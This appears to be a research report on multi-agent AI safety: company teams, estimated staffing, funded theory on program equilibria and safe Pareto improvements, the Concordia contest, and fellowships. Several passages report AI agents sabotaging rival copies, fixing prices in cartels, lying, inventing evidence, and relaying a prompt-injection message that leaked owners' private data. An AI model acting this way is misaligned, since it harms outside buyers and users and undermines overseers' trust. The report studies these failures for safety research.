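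The paper contains no experiments, and part of its case is out of date. It cites evidence that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours, a limit that newer models have passed. As single models become more capable, there is less reason to expect general ability to appear first in a network. The argument from cost still holds, since a company may prefer a cheap specialist to a model that can do everything. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the four layers give strong protection only if they fail for different reasons. That may be difficult when AI systems do some of the checking. The proposal includes AI judges that decide whether an agent has fulfilled a contract, and a judge built on the same model as the agent could share its mistakes.

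Thore Graepel, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, returned to Google DeepMind to lead a team on post-AGI futures, according to *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025). That source does not give the team's size, and post-AGI futures could include much besides interacting agents. Rohin Shah, who directs the company's work on AGI safety and alignment, regards agents that follow other agents' instructions as a new class of risk, according to *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact* (Heaven, 2026).

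Google DeepMind also recruits for multi-agent work with aims other than safety. Its job advertisement *Research Engineer, Multi Agent Learning, DeepMind* (2026) appeared one day after the joint safety fund. The duties are to develop learning algorithms, build large simulations and make experiments run faster, and the advertisement mentions safety only in its general description of the company. Elsewhere at Google, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) rejects the idea of a single giant AI mind, but it is a conceptual paper and fits only the broad count.

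### OpenAI

OpenAI has an Agent Safety team, which trains agents to make better decisions, measures emerging risks and develops ways to oversee agents' actions. Its published description concerns agents and their users, and neither of its job adverts mentions interaction between agents or names the team's leader. OpenAI's job advert *Researcher, Misalignment Research* describes another safety team, which studies how future AGI might become misaligned.

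The OpenAI teams that mention multi-agent work are trying to make AI more capable. Noam Brown, known for AI systems that play poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy, began recruiting for a multi-agent research team in 2024. He called multi-agent systems "a path to even better AI reasoning", according to The Decoder's *What comes after o1*. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Post-Training, Personality* lists multi-agent coordination, coding and computer use among the skills that another team trains.

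OpenAI appears to have no named team for multi-agent safety, although some of its safety staff must now deal with the problem. In August 2026 its researchers gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference about the July incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on another company.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the Frontier Red Team, which it describes as small and places in its policy organisation. Its stated focus for 2026 was highly autonomous, self-improving systems, especially those that act in the physical world or on computer networks, so interacting agents are only part of its work.

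In August the team published *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026), which lists no authors. In one experiment, three copies of the same Claude model, initially unaware of each other, had to rewrite a program in three different languages on a shared machine. Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began sabotaging their work, for example with scripts that kept shutting down rival programs. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had won by force.

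In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test which version of the program performed best, and the losers gave way. This resembles the two companies drawing lots instead of fighting. However, the agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents also gave up on what their users had asked for, so users will not always want their agents to make peace.

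Other experiments tested collusion, conformity and competition. Agents selling the same product in a simulated market agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they could talk privately. They still matched prices through a public list when they had no direct channel. In another test, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their copy of a project's code. That is harmless, but agents that think alike can make the same serious mistake at once. When agents competed for time on a limited system, one run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

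*Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) studied agents working together on one task, such as building a tool to decide which patients with suspected sepsis need urgent care. Teams often behaved less safely than a single agent, partly because each member left problems for the others. The safety gap between teams and single agents was not consistently smaller for more capable models. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, as did having a coordinator write a shared safety specification, but asking the agents to criticise each other's work did not reliably help.

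### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft has published the most detailed tests on agents with different principals. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes staff attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each representing a person, had been posting, trading and messaging for weeks. In one attack, a researcher sent a single agent a message, disguised as a game, with instructions to send back its owner's private data and pass the instructions on. All six agents in the test group received the message and complied. It then circulated for more than 12 minutes and used over 100 model calls, which were charged to the owners.

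In another attack, one false accusation drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented evidence to support it. A few agents began to resist attacks without being specifically instructed to. One wrote a statement about privacy that became a top post, and others later echoed it when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research presents this as an early sign of a defence but did not measure how much protection it gave.

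Gagan Bansal, of Microsoft's AI Frontiers laboratory, is the first of 17 people listed with the study. He also presented *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which agents for customers deal with agents for businesses. The models usually accepted the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. This work grew out of AutoGen and Magentic-One, Microsoft's tools for making groups of agents useful. The same researchers therefore work on both capability and safety, and Microsoft does not present them as a multi-agent safety team.

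Meta is the largest gap in the evidence. Brown worked at its AI laboratory before he joined OpenAI, but there is no comparable record of a Meta team or its output on this problem in 2025 and 2026. Meta may well have people doing this work, but the estimate below does not count them.

### A hard case

One Anthropic experiment shows how hard it can be to separate safety from capability. The Frontier Red Team gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266, compared with 21 for agents working separately. The group used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. In the areas that the separate agents had searched, the two methods were about equally efficient.

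An engineer could use this result to build a better bug-hunting product, and a safety researcher could use it to estimate what a group of hostile agents might do. Such studies can be sorted by whether they measure harm or only how much the agents achieve. The pricing and sabotage experiments measure harm, so they are safety research. The bug hunt measures achievement, but it can reasonably be counted as half safety research because finding security flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands.

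A team's purpose also doesn't reliably predict its effects. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that OpenAI trains agents to work under a coordinating agent and believes this helped make them too willing to defer to other agents. At Anthropic, by contrast, training meant to protect models from hostile agents combined with training on business tasks and led Claude to lie and form cartels in a simulated market.

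### System cards and safety frameworks

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 uses the heading "agentic safety" for tests of malicious use, automated influence campaigns and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 has a similar section. Such tests can show whether one agent obeys a hostile message, but not whether the message would spread from agent to agent, as happened on Microsoft's platform.

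In late August 2026, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, found only two exceptions to this focus on single agents. The Opus 5 card included some basic tests of multi-agent capability, and some cards included results from Vending-Bench Arena, in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. The Arena is the closest of these to a test of agents with different principals, because each agent gains at its rivals' expense. It comes from an outside company, Andon Labs, and is far smaller than the networks that worry Tomašev and colleagues.

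There is a similar gap in the safety frameworks where companies set out the dangers that would make them add safeguards or delay a release. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, but had no separate category for harm from interacting agents. Anthropic recognises in its August 2026 risk report that a model may become misaligned only in certain situations. Anderson thinks the report underestimates the chance that many copies would become misaligned at once.

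### How many people?

The publications above name 23 people whose work fits the narrow count: five at Google DeepMind, 17 at Microsoft, and Jones, who is listed under Anthropic in the table. The low estimate assumes each spent a fifth of a year on this work and adds one full-time equivalent for the unnamed staff behind Anthropic's experiments. The high estimate assumes half a year each and allows for people who are not on any public list, such as members of Graepel's team.

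| Company | Named people | Low estimate (FTE) | Allowance for unnamed staff | High estimate (FTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 1.0 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Microsoft | 17 | 3.4 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1.2 | 8 | 8.5 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Total | 23 | 5.6 | 23 | 34.5 |

The range is therefore about 6 to 35 full-time equivalents in 2026. The allowances are guesses, and two-thirds of the high estimate depends on them. A broad count would be much larger because it would include teams such as Brown's and the multi-agent learning group at DeepMind.

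Even the low figure of six researchers is slightly more than the five that the Cooperative AI Foundation's published grants could have supported full-time. OpenAI advertises salaries of $380,000 to $500,000, plus shares, for its Agent Safety posts. If the other companies pay similar amounts, 6 to 35 researchers cost about $2 million to $18 million a year in salaries alone. Companies may already spend more on this problem than the charities do, and a donor who leaves out company spending could greatly overstate how neglected the problem is.

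### Will the market solve it?

Some people expect companies to fix multi-agent problems without charitable money because customers will not pay for unreliable agents. The argument is convincing when the customer suffers the harm. If a message makes agents leak their owners' data and run up the owners' bills, the owners will complain or leave. The higher rate of truces with Mythos 5 fits this view, as does a test in which newer Claude models were better at detecting that one of their sources was lying.

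The incentive is much weaker when the harm falls on someone else. Suppose three agents sell a product that costs their owners $10 per unit, and competition would bring the price down to $11. If the agents settle on $14 and still sell 1,000 units, buyers pay an extra $3,000, which goes to the owners. Owners who judge their agents by profit will be pleased with that result.

Better models do not necessarily collude less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 simulated businesses, while Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it interacted with other agents much more.

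Competition can hurt careful companies because safety checks cost money and slow agents down. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom" in which safer agents lose business. They suggest safety certificates that let safer agents charge more, and taxes on harm to others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text, making everyone else's searches slower and less accurate, would pay a fee based on how much its text duplicates what is already there. But someone has to run the database and set the fee, which is harder when the agents have no common owner. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' report *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) has a separate chapter on agents controlled by a single organisation.

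Price-fixing is illegal and companies care about their reputations, so the pressure on them doesn't come only from customers. Anthropic left the training it blamed for the cartels out of Opus 4.8, and Anderson reports that the bad behaviour in Vending-Bench Arena disappeared. Opus 4.8 still formed cartels in a third of Andon Labs' other simulations, so the improvement may not have carried over fully. The improvement also depended on someone having built a test in which the collusion was visible.

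The market argument therefore supports the joint fund's decision to leave a company's internal faults to that company, except where its agents collude against outsiders. Companies study collusion and other multi-agent failures, but each mostly tests its own models or platform. When Google DeepMind launched the joint fund, it said that no single laboratory could solve multi-agent safety. A company that wants outside help has reason to make this claim, but it is hard to see how one developer could test what its agents will do among rivals' agents without those rivals' cooperation.

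## Research results and policy changes the money paid for

Charitable money is easier to trace to research than company money because academics usually acknowledge their funders. The table lists six pieces of work that the Cooperative AI Foundation funded or carried out. Most have no separate cost figure, because a grant to a laboratory supports many papers and the foundation's own staff work on several projects.

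| Work | Known funders | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of programs that simulate each other (Carnegie Mellon) | Cooperative AI Foundation, Macroscopic Ventures (as Polaris), Jaan Tallinn's fund | Part of the lab's general funding |
| Concordia contest, 2024 | Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind | No separate figure |
| Learning to influence other learners (University College London) | Cooperative AI Foundation | £10,000 |
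| Whether training makes models spiteful (Center on Long-Term Risk) | Cooperative AI Foundation, Foresight Institute | £74,344 from the first, unknown from the second |
| *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025 | Cooperative AI Foundation | No separate figure |
| Contributions to the EU code of practice | Cooperative AI Foundation | No separate figure |

### Programs that simulate each other

Programs that can read each other's code could settle the two companies' dispute by drawing lots if their code is identical and fighting otherwise. That rule is brittle, because a slight difference in code would lead to a fight even between programs written with the same intent. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz proved that programs can keep almost any reasonable bargain stable, but his proof relied on the same word-for-word comparison.

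In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer asked how much programs could achieve by running each other. Oesterheld had described a simple program of this kind in 2019. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the other program and cooperates only if the simulated program does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but every step has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chain is 20 programs long on average. The last program in the chain cooperates outright, so each program before it cooperates too.

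The prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, shows why a program does worse by defecting against Oesterheld's program. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4. A program that always defects against Oesterheld's gets 4 in 5% of cases and 2 in the rest, an average of 2.1, which is less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

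The method fails with three players because each program simulates two others, each of those simulations starts another 1.9 on average, and the process may never stop. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to work out how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have taken place, then simulates the others with a shortened list. Every simulation therefore has fewer rounds to work through, so the process ends.

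They proved that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. They also proved that without the shared list, programs that rely on simulation cannot sustain all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's result. So AI agents may need a common source of random numbers to reach some bargains.

These results are all mathematical and assume that agents can see and run each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested part of that assumption on language models. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. In a second experiment, models wrote their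 own programs and could read their opponent's previous one. Agents told to use deception did not do much better than their opponents.

These were short programs in Python. An agent whose decisions come directly from a large neural network is far harder to read, which is partly why Cooper and colleagues preferred simulation to methods that require a proof about the other program. Kleiman-Weiner's grant from the foundation is for work on norms, so this paper is not in the table.

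### An SPI in numbers

If programs can enforce almost any bargain, each side will push for the one that favours it. Safe Pareto improvements are meant for parties who cannot settle that disagreement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example in which two countries want the same desert, where geologists have found oil. Each country sends a representative, who can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. The first country picks the row, the second picks the column, and each cell lists the first country's payoff first.

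| | Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Bringing an army is better whatever the other side does, so both representatives come armed and only the four cells at the top left matter. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war that leaves each country with −3.

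The countries may be unable to agree on a split in advance. The desert is worth only 2 in total, so if each country expects its representative to win all of it, no split will satisfy both. They appointed representatives because they did not trust their own judgement of the game, so they may also be unable to say how likely a war is.

An SPI avoids the question. Both countries tell their representatives to come unarmed and to act as if two unarmed demands were as bad as a war, which gives each side −3. The representatives face the same four payoffs as before under different names, so they should make the same choices. A representative who would have demanded the desert with an army will demand it without one. The result changes only when both demand it, in which case the countries get 1 each instead of −3, as the table shows.

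The countries' gain depends on how often their representatives would have fought. In the game's one symmetric equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, each representative makes a demand with probability 1/4, so the probability of war is 1/16 and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. The new instructions raise that payoff to 1. If the representatives would have fought half the time, each country gains 2 on average. If they would never have fought, neither country loses anything, so the countries can adopt the instructions without knowing how likely a war was.

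### When an SPI fails

A country that disarmed alone would lose 5 to an armed rival. Each country's instruction must therefore apply only if the other has given the same one, and each must be able to check the other's instruction.

Checking what the representatives really want is harder. Suppose the first country secretly tells its representative that two unarmed demands are harmless. She will then always demand, because demanding earns 1 instead of 0 against another demand and 2 instead of 1 against a representative who refrains. The second country's representative still treats a clash as −3, so he gives way if he expects her demand. The first country then wins the desert and the second gets nothing, even though the scheme was supposed to leave everyone at least as well off.

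In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) thought the necessary transparency was probably out of reach when the people deciding have a stake in the result. They proposed a "token game" instead, in which the parties themselves write their moves on paper and a binding rule, agreed beforehand, converts each pair of moves into real actions. Outsiders, such as a court, would only have to check afterwards that both sides followed the rule.

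A later paper, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), extends the method to cases where the parties can also pay each other. In one example, two players can each dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If both swerve, each gets 3. If one dares and the other swerves, they get 5 and 1 respectively. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0, so nobody expects that to happen. But conceding produces the highest total, and the players can share it through a binding payment.

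The token game halves every original payoff and adds 2.5. A payoff of −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays at 5. When both players write "dare", a lottery makes them actually dare with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise. Some of the conflict has to remain, because players have no reason to play the token game as they would the original unless its payoffs keep the same pattern. If two dares became harmless, both players would dare more often.

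Without payments, a two-player token game also cannot help if the players might already reach two different results, neither of which can be improved for one player without hurting the other. To estimate how often SPIs exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games at each size from three to nine moves per player. Payments made SPIs much more common and more valuable than earlier methods did. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on one SPI, because they let one player gain directly at the other's expense. The players can then face the original bargaining problem again, over which SPI to use.

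Even a good safe Pareto improvement (SPI) may change how hard people bargain. A country that knows war has become harmless has less reason to be cautious, so its rival may refuse to join the scheme. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda on SPIs gives the example of an agent that demands 60% of a resource whether or not its counterpart joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the counterpart would stay out. The agenda leaves open whether the counterpart should object to this.

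The center's staff have worked on a version for programs that can read each other, which DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé call renegotiation in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Suppose one AI demands half the influence over a successor's values, and another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation, both keep their demands, but if these clash, each proposes the same less destructive fallback, such as a struggle for control without the device. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that each agent would choose this for itself under certain conditions: the agents must commit at the same time, be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments, and not expect agents outside the scheme to bargain harder against those inside it. The center's agenda includes relaxing or examining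 each of these conditions.

An AI could also rule out an SPI by accident. If two systems each bind a successor to demand 60% before either can see what the other has done, a better arrangement may no longer be possible. The center wants to test whether current language models endorse such commitments and then advise AI companies on how to avoid them, but as of April 2026 it had not yet given that advice. It had also found, informally, that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of explanation.

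The table of funded work leaves out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) because the donors in this field cannot claim credit for the original idea. Oesterheld and Conitzer developed it at Duke University, and a US government repository lists the National Science Foundation as the sponsor of *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. In later work at Carnegie Mellon, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) showed that checking whether one game is a safe improvement on another is computationally hard in general but manageable under the assumptions researchers usually make. A PhD fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety charity, paid for Oesterheld's part of that work.

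### The Concordia contest

Researchers can learn little from this kind of theory about how existing AI agents behave. In autumn 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation ran a contest at the NeurIPS conference, using Google DeepMind's Concordia simulation library. The contest's main purpose was to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation among language models, and its secondary purpose was to produce agents that cooperate well.

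Entrants wrote the code around a model and did not train the model itself. The code might do calculations, or give the agent a memory or instructions on what to consider before acting. Everyone used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that richer teams could not win by paying for a better one.

The agents faced five kinds of situation, all in text:

- friends choosing a pub when each has a favourite
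- merchants haggling over prices
- workers deciding whether to strike
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma

Entrants could practise on public versions. The final test used 14 new scenarios with unfamiliar partners, because an agent that cooperates only with partners it knows would be of little use. In some scenarios, most of the group ran the entrant's code, which tested whether the group still cooperated with a few outsiders present. In others, the entrant's agent was a newcomer and had to work out how the group behaved.

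The Cooperative AI Foundation's accounts for 2024 report 878 submissions from 197 participants, of which 15 performed better than the strongest baseline agent. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted agents, and that only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the "rational agent". Most of the others did about as well as that baseline or significantly worse. The counts of 15 and five can both be right, since an agent may beat a baseline by a margin small enough to be luck, and the two sources may be using different baselines.

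The average agent scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Agents did worse in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of which lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The organisers labelled the scenarios before the contest began, so they could not have chosen the labels to fit the results.

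Smith and colleagues also found that the best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. This is awkward for a safety contest because persuasion helps workers organise a strike but would also help an agent talk others into a cartel. Most of the scenarios rewarded cooperation by design, so a high score shows that an agent can find mutual gains but is weaker evidence that it would refuse to cooperate at someone else's expense.

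The scores are also a poor guide to the agents of 2026. The model was small even for 2024 and sometimes produced output unrelated to the task. Several entrants reported much higher scores in practice runs than in the final, so their agents may have been too closely fitted to the public scenarios. The method is more useful today, since the organisers could run the same test with a newer model and compare the results.

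The closest guide to the contest's cost is the $134,175 that the Cooperative AI Foundation gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for its 2023 predecessor, which was for agents trained with reinforcement learning. The 2023 contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams competing for $10,000 in prizes.

### Training agents to shape others, or to spite them

The smallest grant on the foundation's list gave £10,000 to Akbir Khan at University College London for work on "opponent shaping". An ordinary learning agent treats other agents' behaviour as part of its environment. An opponent-shaping agent takes into account that the others are learning too, and that its own actions affect what they learn. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, it could cooperate only after its partner has cooperated. The partner then learns that cooperating brings higher rewards, and both end up better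 off than two agents that each learned to defect.

Khan's project tested existing methods against new kinds of learners and in new environments, and extended them to more complex games. Related but independent work produced a version of Melting Pot, the set of test scenarios used in the 2023 contest, that researchers with little computing power could run. This looks like good value for £10,000, though that sum can hardly have covered the full cost of the research.

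The foundation describes opponent shaping as a way to avoid outcomes that are bad for everyone. But an agent that can teach its partner to cooperate might equally teach it to accept a poor deal. Whether the technique makes AI systems safer depends on the goals of the agent using it, which research on the technique alone cannot determine.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has a project on where spite in AI models comes from. Its experiments test whether models become spiteful after training on constant-sum games such as chess, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount.

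Simple algebra shows why that might happen. Suppose two players divide 100, with one getting *x* and the other 100 − *x*. A selfish player wants the largest *x*. A spiteful player that dislikes its rival's gains as much as it likes its own wants the largest *x* − (100 − *x*), which is 2*x* − 100. Both players prefer the same moves, so a training process that rewards winning cannot favor one over the other.

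Selfish and spiteful players behave differently once their combined payoff can change. Given a choice between 60 for itself with 40 for its rival, and 50 for itself with 10 for its rival, a selfish player takes the 60. A spiteful player takes the 50 because that increases its lead from 20 to 40, even though it gives up 10 to reduce its rival's payoff by 30. An AI system trained mostly on games with winners and losers could behave well until it reached a situation where it could harm others by giving up something itself.

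The Cooperative AI Foundation's description of the grant suggests that if the reward does not determine which of the two motives a model learns, the data it saw earlier may. The project investigates whether a model is more likely to pick up a goal during later reinforcement learning if its earlier data contained more behaviour that fits the goal. If so, developers might prevent spite by changing that data, without giving up competitive games.

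The Center on Long-Term Risk had not published the results by the end of 2025. The algebra shows only that spite would be consistent with the training, not that models acquire it. A selfish motive is simpler, and models may learn that instead. Finding that they do would also be useful, because it would remove one reason to worry about competitive training.

### The 2025 report on multi-agent risks

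*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which the Cooperative AI Foundation announced on 19 February 2025, was meant as a general reference for researchers and policymakers. It also aims to explain how multi-agent risks differ from those of a single system. Individual experiments are hard for outsiders to use without an account of what can go wrong and why.

The report classifies failures by the agents' goals. Besides conflict and collusion, it includes miscoordination, in which agents have the same goal but fail to act together, as when two cars trying to avoid each other swerve the same way. The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can worsen another. For example, better communication helps agents coordinate but also helps them fix prices.

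The report then describes seven risk factors, any of which can contribute to more than one kind of failure.

| Risk factor | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents hide or lack facts that a bargain depends on |
| Network effects | A small change or error spreads through connected agents |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours agents that behave badly |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other in runaway loops |
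| Commitment problems | Agents cannot make their promises believable, or can make threats too believable |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that no member has |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents offer attackers new ways in |

The list includes Clifton's two causes of conflict, private information and commitment problems. The other factors extend well beyond AI conflict, and several reappear in the joint fund's research agenda. The classification is useful because it gives people from different fields a shared vocabulary for these problems, which Dafoe and colleagues thought was missing in 2020. It does not show how likely any of the failures is.

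### The European code of practice

The foundation used this classification before it published the report. In 2024 it submitted a shortened draft to the European Union's consultation on a code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It then joined two working groups, one on classifying risks and the other on reducing them.

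The foundation says that later drafts of the code included most of the additions on multi-agent risks it had proposed for the classification. This is the foundation's own judgement, and some of the additions may have been dropped before the final version.

The final code, published in July 2025, still covers part of the subject. Its list of model tendencies that can be sources of large-scale risk includes colluding with other AI systems, and miscoordination or conflict with them. These are the three kinds of failure in the foundation's report, so its claim to have had some influence is believable. This overlap does not prove that the foundation was responsible, because many other organisations took part and all three terms were already common in research on multi-agent systems.

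The code gives these tendencies a fairly minor place. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harm from interacting AI systems is not on this list. The code mentions collusion as something that might contribute to a risk, for instance if several systems together escaped human control. A company could consider collusion without testing groups of agents.

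Little public evidence suggests that the wording has changed what developers do. More than a year after the final code, nearly all the safety tests in the system cards Anderson reviewed still concerned single agents. Companies also report to European regulators in documents the public may not see, and those could show some effect.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The foundation's impact report is the obvious place to check whether the work depended on its money. Tilli wrote that the report concentrates on what the foundation did and why it expected this to help. She also mentioned "many early indications" that the work was promising, but the foundation chose and described these itself, and somebody else may have been willing to pay for a promising project. Anonymous reviewers assessed whether the research in the Concordia paper was sound, not whether it needed the money.

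The foundation could run a better test by asking the promising applicants it turned down in 2024 what became of their research. If most did it with other money, the foundation's grants probably make less difference than they seem to, whereas the grants matter more if most dropped it. The comparison would be imperfect, because the successful proposals were presumably better, but it would take little more than a few emails.

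Without such a test, the history of each piece of work is the best guide. The theory from Carnegie Mellon would probably have continued in some form, because its main ideas came before the laboratory and its researchers were able to attract money from public funders and other charities. The donors may have sped up the work and expanded it. Having the theory sooner is useful if companies will soon give agents the power to make binding commitments, but much less useful if the results go unused for ten years.

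The center could probably have paid for the experiments on spite from its own reserves, in which case the two grants mostly freed its money for other purposes. The Concordia contest is a more mixed case. Google DeepMind had built the software and helped organise and sponsor the contest, and it could easily have afforded the rest of the cost. But a company has less reason than a charity to spend months running a contest for outsiders, and this one was designed to bring in people not yet working on the subject.

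The foundation's own report and its policy work look hardest to replace. Few organisations had staff whose job was to write about multi-agent risks for a general audience, or to attend working groups and suggest wording about those risks. University researchers get little credit for either. Both also cost little, since a small staff did them alongside many other tasks.

None of the six pieces of work appears to be part of a deployed AI system. Concordia is a research tool, the programs that simulate each other exist mainly in proofs, and the center was still preparing its case for SPIs in 2026. The center's work on inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has tested, is the closest any of the funded groups has come to influencing a commercial model, but that technique works on one model at a time.

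## Training programmes and where their participants went

Donors also paid to train people, hoping they would keep working on the problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation paused its fellowship plans in 2023 to focus on research grants, then opened its first PhD fellowship in autumn 2024. The Center on Long-Term Risk has run a summer fellowship since 2020, so some of its early fellows have had time to build careers.

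### The foundation's programmes

| Participants | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer school | About 50 | 46 | Over 65 | 45 |
| Retreat for senior researchers | About 30 | 38 | Unknown | Unknown |
| New PhD fellows | – | – | 16 | 14 |
| Cape Town fellowship | – | – | – | 10 |

The figures are for places filled, and the same people often took part in several programmes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *'Cooperative AI Summer School 2026' Event Recap* (2026) names eight people who won prizes or honourable mentions, and six of them were already PhD fellows or had taken part in the Cape Town fellowship. One of the six, Nathaniel Sauerberg, who co-wrote the papers on token games, had also been a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk and a MATS scholar, so adding up participants across programmes would count him four times.

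The number of applicants for the first PhD fellowship is uncertain. The accounts give 150, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025) gives 177. The second round drew 240 applications, which the foundation called a 35% increase. It was therefore using the higher figure, since the increase from 150 would be 60%.

Funding for living costs shrank even as interest grew. Eight of the first 16 fellows received full funding, and the other eight received only smaller benefits. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026), the next round offered up to $40,000 a year for living expenses, for up to three years, but only to fellows ranked in the top 1% of applicants, probably two or three people. The foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*, open for applications until 20 December 2026, has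 no living stipend.

Many of the first fellows were already in the field. Six of the 16 had a supervisor who also received one of the foundation's research grants, and a seventh, Chandler Smith, worked for the foundation as a research engineer. These fellows would probably have studied something similar anyway, though the money may have helped them stay in research. In 2026, only three of the 14 fellows had such a supervisor.

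Most of the fellows' subjects belong in the broad count. Smith and Julia Karbing work on multi-agent security, and Aashiq Muhamed, who joined in 2026, looks inside models for the mechanisms behind collusion. But others build agents that imitate human drivers, or study how AI can help groups of people deliberate.

The summer school lasts four or five days. In 2025 it was meant to give students "a firm grounding" in the field, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Summer School 2025* (2025). For 2026 the foundation wanted people already working in or studying cooperative AI, so that school was more for helping people in the field than for recruiting newcomers. If the school and the retreat account for all of the foundation's spending on events in 2024, it spent about £3,000 per participant.

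Retreats bring together established researchers, so they add few people to the field, but they can change what attendees work on. After the 2024 retreat, most survey respondents reported that the retreat had led to new projects or collaborations.

The foundation created the online course in 2024, and it could reach far more people at little cost. Impact Academy India used part of it in a course on AI safety careers. The foundation's accounts do not include the number of people who have taken it.

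Africa's first cooperative AI fellowship ran in Cape Town for three months and ended in April 2026. AI Safety South Africa organised it with money and research oversight from the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to the foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The organisers' appeal for donations on Manifund, *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, put the cost at about $20,500 per fellow. At that price, the ten fellows cost about $205,000, of which the foundation had pledged $100,000. The organisers had wanted 12 to 15 fellows and had over 1,000 applicants, so money limited the number of places. Two of the foundation's first PhD fellows helped run the programme, one as research manager and the other as an assistant mentor.

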